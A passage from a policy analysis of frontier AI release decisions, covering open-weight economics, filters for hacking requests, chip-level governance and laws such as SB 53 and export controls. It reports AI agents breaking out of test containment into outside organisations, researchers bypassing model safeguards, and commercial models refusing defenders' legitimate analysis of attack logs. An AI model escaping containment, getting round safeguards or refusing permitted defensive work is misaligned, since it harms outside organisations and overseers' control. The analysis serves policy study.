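Developers also have commercial reasons to publish weights. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) describes a game between a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's model. With a closed model, the developer takes a share of the revenue but pays to run the model. With an open one, it gives up that revenue for indirect rewards such as reputation, and users pay the running costs. A developer with a weak model may gain from partly opening it, because the specialist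 will then improve it. A developer with a strong model usually does better by keeping it closed, since customers will pay for it as it is.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds the effect of customers' experience. A company that builds products on one model learns how to adapt it, which gives it a reason to stay. Openness here includes documentation and tools as well as weights. If the learning is weak, the developer opens its model fully and charges a high fee before the customer leaves. If it is stronger, the developer restricts openness so that its published tools do not help the customer switch to a rival. If it is very strong, the developer charges little and becomes more open again, though not fully, because experience now keeps the customer loyal.

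Under both models, a developer can change its policy without becoming more or less concerned about misuse. Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025, but released Muse Spark in 2026 only through its own apps and an API. DeepSeek's framework leaves its motive similarly unclear, because the L3 models it might keep closed are also the ones that would earn the most from paid access.

Moonshot had a more immediate reason to publish its model's weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that competition among these hosts, which include Amazon and Microsoft, pushes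 the price towards the cost of computing. That hurts closed rivals that need a profit on each sale.

A developer that competes by offering cheap, downloadable models is hard to deter through reciprocity. If Anthropic released its next model sooner to punish DeepSeek, DeepSeek's models would still be cheaper and downloadable, and DeepSeek could train on the new model's answers.

### Pressures that reach these developers

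A company's reputation in the West restrains it less if it gives away its model weights. A customer who runs DeepSeek's model on its own machines pays DeepSeek nothing, so DeepSeek loses no sale if that customer leaves in protest. This may help explain why DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the Safety Index questionnaire. Mistral is a Western company, so nationality is only part of the explanation.

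China's government has more influence over the Chinese developers, but has not decided what it wants. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping, in a July speech, called for the world both to "encourage open source and openness" and to "ensure security and controllability". A 2023 regulation likewise gives development and security equal weight. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding flaws. Moonshot announced its curbs about a week later. It must have chosen its training data before the proposal, but may have known the proposal was coming, so its restraint could owe as much to the government as to any norm among developers. Z.ai's delay came two months before the proposal.

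Cloud hosts could refuse to offer a model whose developer had published no safety tests, but any host that did so would lose business to the others, and an attacker could still download the weights. Corporate customers seem to push mainly towards openness. Inc. Russia notes that companies with confidential data would turn to Alibaba or Moonshot if DeepSeek closed its best models. The Manhattan Institute, which wants more American open releases, says independent tests found Chinese models far easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards. It says developers keep choosing the Chinese models anyway, largely because of price.

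### Whom withholding delays

If similar models are spreading anyway, withholding one delays only the people who cannot get a substitute. Commey (2026) analyses this mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, distinguishing sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, from casual attackers and from the many scattered defenders who maintain software. Sophisticated attackers may steal weights, distil a closed model or buy access through intermediaries, while a small defender often can do none of these.

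In the model, each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute. If *λ* is the rate at which a group finds one, the chance that it has one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*), and the average wait is 1/*λ* years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Casual attackers have a rate near zero. Publishing the weights immediately raises every group's chance to 100%, with these effects after one year:

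| Group | Chance of a substitute if the developer withholds | Gain from immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Casual attackers | About 0% | About 100 points |

Withholding gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage over defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes at a higher rate, as they do here. If the attackers' rate were 0.2 and the defenders' were 1.5, release would add 82 points for the attackers and only 22 for the defenders, and withholding would mostly delay the attackers.

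The best policy depends on more than this condition. The developer must also consider that casual attackers gain most from release and that nobody can recall published weights, as well as how much damage each group can do with the model. In Commey's calculations, keeping a model closed works best when casual misuse would be severe and sophisticated attackers find substitutes slowly.

A temporary head start helps only if defenders install their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders complete this work at a rate *μ* and the head start lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is

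*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *λ* is now the sophisticated attackers' rate. With Commey's value of 2.5 for *μ*, a wait of two weeks, like Z.ai's, succeeds 9% of the time. Ten weeks, about the length of Glasswing's announced head start, gives 35%, and a year gives 70%. If defenders are slow (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers quick (*λ* = 4), even an unlimited wait succeeds only 11% of the time.

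Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with removable safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and almost unrestricted weights in 6.8%. Removable safeguards do well because they still discourage casual attackers. These percentages are not probabilities, because Commey did not estimate any of the rates from data and the results depend on the ranges assumed. Permanent control's share rises from 7.7% to 32.3% when those ranges widen.

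In the model, one group's chance of finding a substitute is also independent of another's. This fits theft and secret development, but not the case that matters most for a norm, in which a rival publishes open weights and every group gets the substitute on the same day. Withholding may hold back casual attackers almost completely until that day, but afterwards it delays hardly anyone who can run the rival's model. Some people would still lack the hardware, since Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3.

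### The case for publishing weights

Open weights have benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. AISI warns about their dangers but also uses them for safety research that requires looking inside a model. Users can keep their data private and adapt the model to their work, and no supplier can alter or withdraw it. In July 2026 a coalition of developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued that open weights also strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. Several of the signatories sell services built on such models, but their customers also benefit. Commey adds that a closed developer may restrict a model more than the public interest requires, because it profits from controlling access even when this makes no one safer.

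The Manhattan Institute proposes that American developers publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in exchange for an antitrust exemption that lets them cooperate on security. The institute accepts that few models would be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best example of a defensive benefit. The company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with commercial AI models, but they refused because the records contained real attack code. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence private. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*,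 Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated. He says hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

Commey notes that incident responders could get the same benefit by running a vetted, unpublished model on their own machines, or by using a hosted model with an emergency mode that accepts attack code from identified users. Either option would have worked for Hugging Face. Volunteer maintainers of small software projects would be less likely to qualify, and they have the fewest other ways to get such a model.

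## Technical limits compared with voluntary norms

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can block requests it considers too dangerous, which nobody can do once the weights are public. But the developer runs these controls, so it can also loosen them. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed other controls that would limit the developer itself, built into chips or divided among several parties.

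### Limits that developers place on users

The developer of a hosted model decides what each customer's account may do, trains the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, and runs classifiers that check requests and answers. The developer also uses software to monitor each account for suspicious patterns, and can suspend an account or stop a task that is already running. Developers were using all of these controls by December 2026.

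OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes how the company combined several controls on hacking-related work in February 2026. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse requests for help with tasks such as stealing passwords, and automated monitors looked for suspicious activity. People whose legitimate work set off these controls could verify their identity, and some research teams could apply for a more permissive model. In April, OpenAI added more tiers and gave customers in the highest tiers a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's narrower release of Mythos Preview that month.

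Developers need such tiers because filters miss some malicious requests and block some legitimate ones. Suppose a model receives a million security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 1% of the others. The filter stops 900 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones. A stricter filter would block even more defenders. A developer that knows which customers are defenders can relax the filter for them alone. An identity check doesn't reveal what a customer intends, but it gives investigators a name if the customer misuses the model.

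According to OpenAI, the relaxed filter in its programme for defenders is a setting that an administrator enables for a user or a project, after which the user can turn on "reduced refusals" for a particular request. With at least one model, software that omits the setting gets the standard safeguards.

### How reliable these limits are

OpenAI's own tests suggest that its technical limits improved during 2026 but still let some harmful requests through. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests designed to defeat its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. These figures come from the company that sells both models, and they don't show how much damage the answers to the other requests could do, or how many of the users who made them the account monitoring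 would catch.

Stronger safeguards also interrupt legitimate work more often. Before the launch, OpenAI warned that Astra's protections might mistake legitimate activity for misuse (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

Developers also use technical limits to contain their models during tests, but these have failed repeatedly. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had broken into outside organisations. KTVU reported that Anthropic identified three affected organisations after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Even a very low failure rate can therefore do real harm. Meta blamed an incorrect setting during tests by an outside company.

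These failures are only indirect evidence about public products, which have additional safeguards. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody can now check that directly. The failures do show that a company can wrongly believe it has isolated a model.

### Controls that would limit the developer

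An inspector walking through a data centre would find no physical trace of which computations the owner had run. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) therefore argues for monitoring computations as they happen and, ideally, blocking forbidden ones. It uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for technologies that would build such controls into chips.

#### Location checks

The simplest mechanism reports where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip returns a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the delay is 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. The result is trustworthy only while the chip's cryptographic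 key stays secret.

In December 2026, location checks existed for only some chips. Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, began as optional software. The hardware news site Wccftech reported that it had no "kill switch" to disable chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool, which by then covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

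The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make chipmakers track the location of advanced processors. A House committee passed it in March, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported, but it had not become law by early December. The chip industry's trade association had called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

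These measures are meant to catch smugglers, so a chip that reports from an authorised data centre in Texas would pass every check even if its owner released a dangerous model.

#### Counting and licensing

A second proposal would limit how much a chip can compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), H100 chips already contain counters for mathematical operations, memory use and power. Manufacturers could add circuits that enforce a maximum set by a licence. In a more ambitious design, a separate processor in a tamper-proof case would monitor every instruction and data transfer to and from the AI chip.

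*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a licensing scheme in which an authority gives each chip a budget of operations and the chip counts the operations it performs. When the budget runs out, the chip shuts down or slows sharply until the authority renews the licence. With a budget of 10²¹ operations, a chip performing 400 trillion operations a second would need a new licence after 29 days. The authority could therefore stop a long training run by declining to renew the licences, provided that nobody could forge them.

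Chips could also produce certificates that record what they have computed, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes. If an inspector knows that a company ran 10,000 chips almost continuously, but its certificates account for the work of only 9,000, the company has to explain what the other 1,000 were doing. Chips could lose some of their functions if they received no confirmation of their certificates within a set time.

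As of December 2026, no government required such licences or certificates. Foster plans to propose a law in 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify their licences before connecting. Even after a law passed, it would take more than a year for new chips to replace a large share of the existing ones, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Adding controls to old chips could be faster but less reliable, because inspectors would first have to find them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that training methods are getting better at combining different kinds of hardware, which makes it more important to register older chips too.

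#### Shared release keys

Unlike chip licences, which control the amount of computing, a shared key could control a particular model. A developer would encrypt the weights and divide the key among several parties, such as the company, a government testing centre and independent evaluators. The model would run only after enough of them had supplied their parts. Cryptographers have known how to divide a secret in this way since 1979, but no frontier developer has publicly adopted the method for its release decisions.

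Suppose five parties hold parts of a key and any three can unlock the model. If each has a 70% chance of refusing an unsafe release, and they decide independently, the group blocks the release 84% of the time. If each has only a 30% chance of refusing, the group blocks it 16% of the time, compared with 30% if one party decided alone. Dividing the key is therefore useful only if most holders would refuse an unsafe release.

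A shared key also restrains the developer only if the developer cannot keep a usable copy of the weights. The developer trains the model, so it normally has the unencrypted weights before it asks anyone else to hold a key. The hardware would have to keep the weights locked from the start of training, so a shared key would need the same kind of chip as licences.

#### Outside control of computing power

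Data centre owners can already refuse customers, and the US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips. A bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would also give the department clear authority over renting these chips from abroad, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The existing restrictions and the bill mainly target China, and neither controls when an American company releases a model.

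Amodei has suggested that government could slow development by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, or by blocking them from training and deploying models without matching safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers the second approach because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. That approach would also require someone to judge each model, whereas a chip can enforce the first by counting operations.

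Hardware limits are better suited to slowing AI development than to controlling releases, because developing a more capable model takes a lot of computing power, while providing a finished model to its first users takes far less. In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier developers wrote that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

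### Who keeps the limit switched on

A technical limit that a developer can switch off restrains the developer only to the extent that a norm, a contract or a law deters it from doing so. If a rival gives the public unrestricted access to a hacking model, the developer might keep the filter on its own model because it fears criticism, has promised a business partner to keep the filter, or could face prosecution for removing it. Amodei similarly writes that control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

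OpenAI loosened its limits for vetted defenders in April and August 2026, which shows how easily a developer can adjust such limits. It had sound safety reasons, but Fortune (2026) reports that it also regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. When demand for wider access is both legitimate and profitable, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company has loosened a limit for good reasons.

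A built-in limit can slow a company down in ways a promise can't, because removing it takes time, leaves records and usually requires several people.

Technical limits vary in how long they take to change. An engineer may be able to change a filter's threshold in minutes, while replacing a security system could take months. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it again. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards delayed its research and cost a great deal. This is good evidence that a limit can hold for a while even when it is expensive. But the review took time because OpenAI chose to carry it out, and a company in more of a hurry could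 have restored everything at once.

Records of when a developer removes a safeguard can make a rival's threat more effective. In the repeated game between developers A and B, if B can see A removing a safeguard and respond in the same round that A launches, A does better by keeping its promise, however impatient it is. This only works if someone outside A can read the records in time. Google took four months to disclose its model's break-ins, and only did so after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

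Embedded evaluators could read such records sooner, but the current ones can't stop a release. In his commentary on Amodei's proposals, thezvi raises the same objection to tests and audits, which he thinks don't restrain developers unless someone has to act on the results.

Requiring several approvals helps if the approvers are independent. Suppose three managers must all agree to remove a safeguard, and each has a 30% chance of refusing an improper request. If they decide separately, there is a 66% chance that at least one refuses. If all three follow the chief executive, the chance falls to 30%. Managers at the same company share a boss and usually own its stock, so the true chance is probably lower than 66%.

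The reply is therefore strongest for a hasty decision or a single reckless employee, and much weaker for a company whose leaders have decided to match a rival, because those leaders can assign the engineers, sign the approvals and accept the records.

### Comparison of norms and limits

The last column describes a system that covers most advanced chips or locks individual models, which did not exist in December 2026.

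| | Voluntary norm | Limit on users, run by the developer | Limit on the developer, run by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can lift it? | The developer | The developer, for one customer or for everyone | The licensing authority, or enough of the key holders |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Often at a public launch, but seldom inside the company | Seldom, because the developer holds the logs | Yes, if the chips report and the reports are genuine |
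| What does a breach cost? | Reputation, or the restraint of rivals | A user can lose access; the developer pays only if a norm, contract or law applies | Chips can stop working, and a law may add penalties |
| Does it bind rivals? | Only if they accept it | No | Yes, if they need the same chips or keys |
| Can anyone undo a breach? | The developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not public weights | The developer can close an account, but not recall the answers | The authority can stop further computing, but not erase copied weights |
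| How does it fail? | A rival goes first, or the promise is vague | The filter misses a request, or the developer loosens it | Older chips escape it, a key leaks, or the authority approves too easily |

An outside limit would be the hardest for a developer to evade, but its mistakes would affect more people. A developer that sets its filter badly harms its own customers, whereas a faulty licensing system could shut down chips at hospitals or universities along with a careless developer's. Foreign buyers may also distrust an outside limit. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a hidden way into secure systems, which Nvidia denies. If this distrust led Chinese developers to switch to domestic chips, the limit would apply to fewer rivals.

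### Opening a hacking model to the public

OpenAI faced this decision with GPT-6 Astra, which it released to customers in September while limiting the most advanced hacking features to testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

A norm alone could have supported a longer wait, like the one for Mythos, because anyone could have seen OpenAI break it by releasing the full model. But Anthropic was already selling a restricted model of the same class, and waiting longer would have left the customers for such models to Anthropic.

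OpenAI's limits on users made Astra's release easier to justify, because the company could sell the model for ordinary work while blocking most hacking requests. Without them, it would have had to choose between releasing the whole model and withholding it. The limits probably shortened the wait for release. A technical limit can also lengthen the wait when a company finds it inadequate, as Anthropic did with its classifiers that autumn. Each company set its own standard for when a filter was good enough.

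If criminals had started to misuse Astra, OpenAI could have tightened its filters or closed their accounts, though it couldn't have recalled attack code they already had. That is a good argument for releasing such a model in steps and only through the developer's servers. But OpenAI's filters couldn't have restrained a rival that published similar weights.

None of the outside limits could have decided the matter in September. A location check would only have shown where OpenAI's chips were. A licensing authority could have refused to renew the chips' licenses, but that would also have stopped the older models running on them, unless the hardware could distinguish between models. A shared key would have suited the decision best because it locks a single model. But the key holders could have limited Astra to testers only if the hardware also controlled who could use it. Otherwise, once they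 unlocked it, OpenAI would again have decided which customers got which abilities.

For a decision like this in 2026, filters were the main means of reducing casual misuse, and the developer judged for itself when they were good enough. A norm could influence that judgement but could not replace the filters.

### When a built-in restriction survives competition

A restriction that its user cannot lift has an advantage over a promise, because other people can rely on it without trusting the user. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) examines whether people would keep choosing such a restriction. The paper is theoretical and has no data on real users. Its model covers people who choose an AI to act for them, but not developers' release decisions.

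Two strangers play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each chooses an AI to act for them. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can also cheat. Some people are selfish, and the others are conditional cooperators, who like cooperating but only with someone likely to do the same. Players can't see which type a stranger is, but they can see which AI the stranger has chosen.

In the paper's numerical example, two people who cooperate get 3 each and two who cheat get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3. Without AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population, because below that the risk of meeting a cheat is too high. With the moral AI, some cooperation is possible once they make up more than one sixth. A conditional cooperator who chooses this AI shows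 that she will cooperate, and other conditional cooperators then cooperate too.

The moral AI's restriction makes cooperation possible, but selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and exploit those who choose the moral one. If conditional cooperators are 40% of the population, 70% of them choose the moral AI. Selfish people then earn 2.12 on average, while conditional cooperators earn 1.31, not counting the satisfaction they get from cooperating. The model assumes that the type with the higher earnings becomes more common over time, so the share of conditional cooperators falls and demand for the moral AI eventually disappears. When conditional cooperators are 20% of the population, only a fifth of them choose it, and at one sixth nobody does.

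Ao and Wu then relax three assumptions. If people can see a stranger's AI only half the time, the moral AI disappears sooner, when conditional cooperators fall to a third of the population. A restriction that nobody notices still exposes its user to cheats without persuading anyone to cooperate. If the restriction instead fails 10% of the time, leaving its user free to cheat, people keep choosing it for longer, until conditional cooperators fall to 15.5%, slightly below one sixth. This is because others still mostly trust it and its user sometimes gains from the failure.

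The restriction is most likely to last if people can refuse to deal with anyone who lacks it. Everyone, including selfish people, may then choose the moral AI because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Both types of people earn 3, so neither displaces the other. In other possible outcomes, selfish people still do better even though everyone has the right to refuse.

The comparison with developers is loose because a developer can usually remove its own filter and can't refuse to compete with a rival that has none. But customers and suppliers can refuse to deal with that rival. A bank might buy only models with safeguards that an outsider has tested, or a chip supplier might sell only to developers that accept monitoring. The chip supplier would have more influence, because a developer can find other customers more easily than another source of advanced chips.

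## Laws that back promises and release limits

Customers and chip suppliers can put pressure on one careless developer, but a government can apply the same rule to every developer that sells in its territory. Legal penalties give a developer more to lose by breaking a promise, and investigations make a breach more likely to be discovered. A law also gives each developer a reason to believe that its rivals will wait to release their models too.

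A modest legal penalty can help if reputation already discourages early release. In the example with two developers, suppose customers and journalists impose a penalty of 7 on a company only if it releases early while the other waits. Developer A should then wait only if it thinks B is at least 80% likely to wait. Adding a legal penalty that averages 2 for every early releaser, allowing for the chance of escaping it, lowers that threshold to 40%. If the legal penalty is above 4, A does better by waiting whatever it expects B to do. Without the reputational penalty, a legal penalty of 5 would fail, because A could still earn 11 by releasing early while B waits, compared with 10 for waiting.

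### Holding companies to their own words

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with the framework. They can change the framework, but must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

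Launching a model without a safety report, as happened with Grok 4 in 2025, would now risk a fine, but a small one. In the earlier example, an early release brought in an extra $300 million, so California would have to prove 300 separate violations for fines alone to cancel the gain. SB 53 probably deters companies more through reputation than through fines, since a court's finding is harder to dismiss than a watchdog's complaint.

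The Midas Project invoked SB 53 in February 2026 in its dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, alleging that the company had broken its own framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI denied this and pointed to the safety report it had published with the model, which explained when the framework's safeguards against misalignment applied. OpenAI broke no promise if that explanation only clarified the framework, but if it changed the framework, the company had in effect rewritten its promise on the day of the launch. No known ruling or penalty settles the question.

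A law that enforces a company's written commitments also gives the company a reason to promise less. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that a developer will write one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic may also have wanted a stable legal document while it kept revising its main policy. Either way, its more ambitious statements may be harder to enforce.

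#### Consumer-protection law

Older laws against deceiving the public cover a much wider range of statements. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August 2026, warning that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that the tests were safe to run. No court had ordered this. A long pause could also have reduced safety, because developers use such tests to find out whether a model is too dangerous to release.

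California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The article describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, not claims under SB 53. After the subpoena, OpenAI told CBS News that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

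OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra the day after California sued, so the lawsuit did not delay that release, though the months of investigation before the suit may have made OpenAI more careful. Florida's attorney general sought more direct control by asking for a temporary injunction against further frontier work without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. No court is publicly known to have stopped OpenAI's work.

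The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It normally obtains an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. An FTC case could therefore turn a voluntary safety promise into a binding one, but probably too late to affect the release that prompted the case.

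#### Anthropic's share prospectus

Under securities law, people who buy shares sold with a prospectus that contains a serious falsehood or omission can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October 2026, that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft. The company warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*.

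The filing also described four Anthropic models that had reached outside systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Hindustan Times calls these incidents previously undisclosed. Anthropic had already announced several break-ins by its models, so perhaps only some details were new. Still, a company about to sell shares has a strong legal reason to reveal facts it might otherwise leave out.

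The prospectus also helps explain why delaying a release is costly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company warned that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. It also warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that harm Anthropic, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports.

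Securities law requires Anthropic to tell investors the truth about how cautious it is, but sets no minimum level of caution. The company can warn investors that it might delay a model or misjudge a release, and these warnings make it harder for shareholders to sue later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. That conclusion was somewhat too strong, because the prospectus also disclosed a delay that Anthropic had chosen alone, and the company announced a hold on general releases five weeks later. OpenAI had postponed its own listing, so rivals had no comparable document that disclosed its delays.

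### Powers over a release

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires approval before a launch. The RAISE Act requires developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups Illinois' SB 315, which Anthropic supported in early 2026, with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation. He argued in June that the risks had become clear enough to go beyond transparency.

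The European Union has stronger formal powers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

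For a large developer, this is a much bigger threat than SB 53's $1 million. Anthropic had revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, according to thezvi, so 3% would be about $1.05 billion. If an early release were worth $300 million, that fine would deter it whenever the chance of paying exceeded 29%. The Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, which gives each developer some assurance that its competitors face the same rules there. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to launch, and they can release a model elsewhere first. As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have restricted or recalled a frontier model.

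### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The US government has restricted who can access a developer's models, which the EU so far has not done. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models. This included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law can treat the transfer of technology to a foreigner in the country as an export.

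Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The models were already in use, so the government had in effect reversed a release.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials acted after a US company told them that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to their hacking abilities. The law firm identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the department require a licence when technology might reach foreign military intelligence services.

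The department had not used either ground this way before. In January 2025 it had issued a rule that controlled model weights, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, but it had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

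On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order to let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but he kept the restriction on Fable 5. The following week he lifted the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying "a license is no longer required". According to DW, he lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with the government. The order had lasted roughly two and a half to three weeks.

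Anthropic argued that the order lacked transparency and clear technical evidence (Paganini, 2026, *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models*). In *AI #173*, thezvi objected more specifically that the supposed bypass used ordinary defensive work on code, and that older public models could find the same weaknesses. If so, the order gave the public little protection, because attackers could have used those models instead. The government had a better case if Fable made such work much faster or more reliable than the older models did, but officials published no evidence that would let outsiders judge this.

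The order also shows that a law can restrain one developer without assuring it that others are restrained. OpenAI and Google could keep selling their models while Anthropic's were offline. The government had put Anthropic in the position of the company that waits alone in the example.

The order may still have influenced the company's rivals. On 26 June, another developer said that it was giving its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, as a short-term step towards wider release. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for such cooperation, and no law required the developer to take part. But the government had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier, which made its request hard to refuse.

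By early December 2026, governments had used their powers as follows.

| Rule | Strongest power over a developer | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | An allegation against OpenAI, but no known penalty |
| California's consumer-protection and nuisance laws | Court orders and penalties | Lawsuit against OpenAI, undecided |
| Federal ban on deception | An FTC order, with penalties for breaking it | Investigation of several developers |
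| Securities law | Damages to investors | Anthropic disclosed its training delay; no known case over a broken safety promise |
| EU AI Act | Restricting or recalling a model; fines of up to 3% of revenue | No known order against a frontier model |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Disclosure of safety practices | No known case |
| New York's RAISE Act | Fines of up to $3 million | Not yet in effect |
| US export controls | Requiring a licence for access | Two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 |

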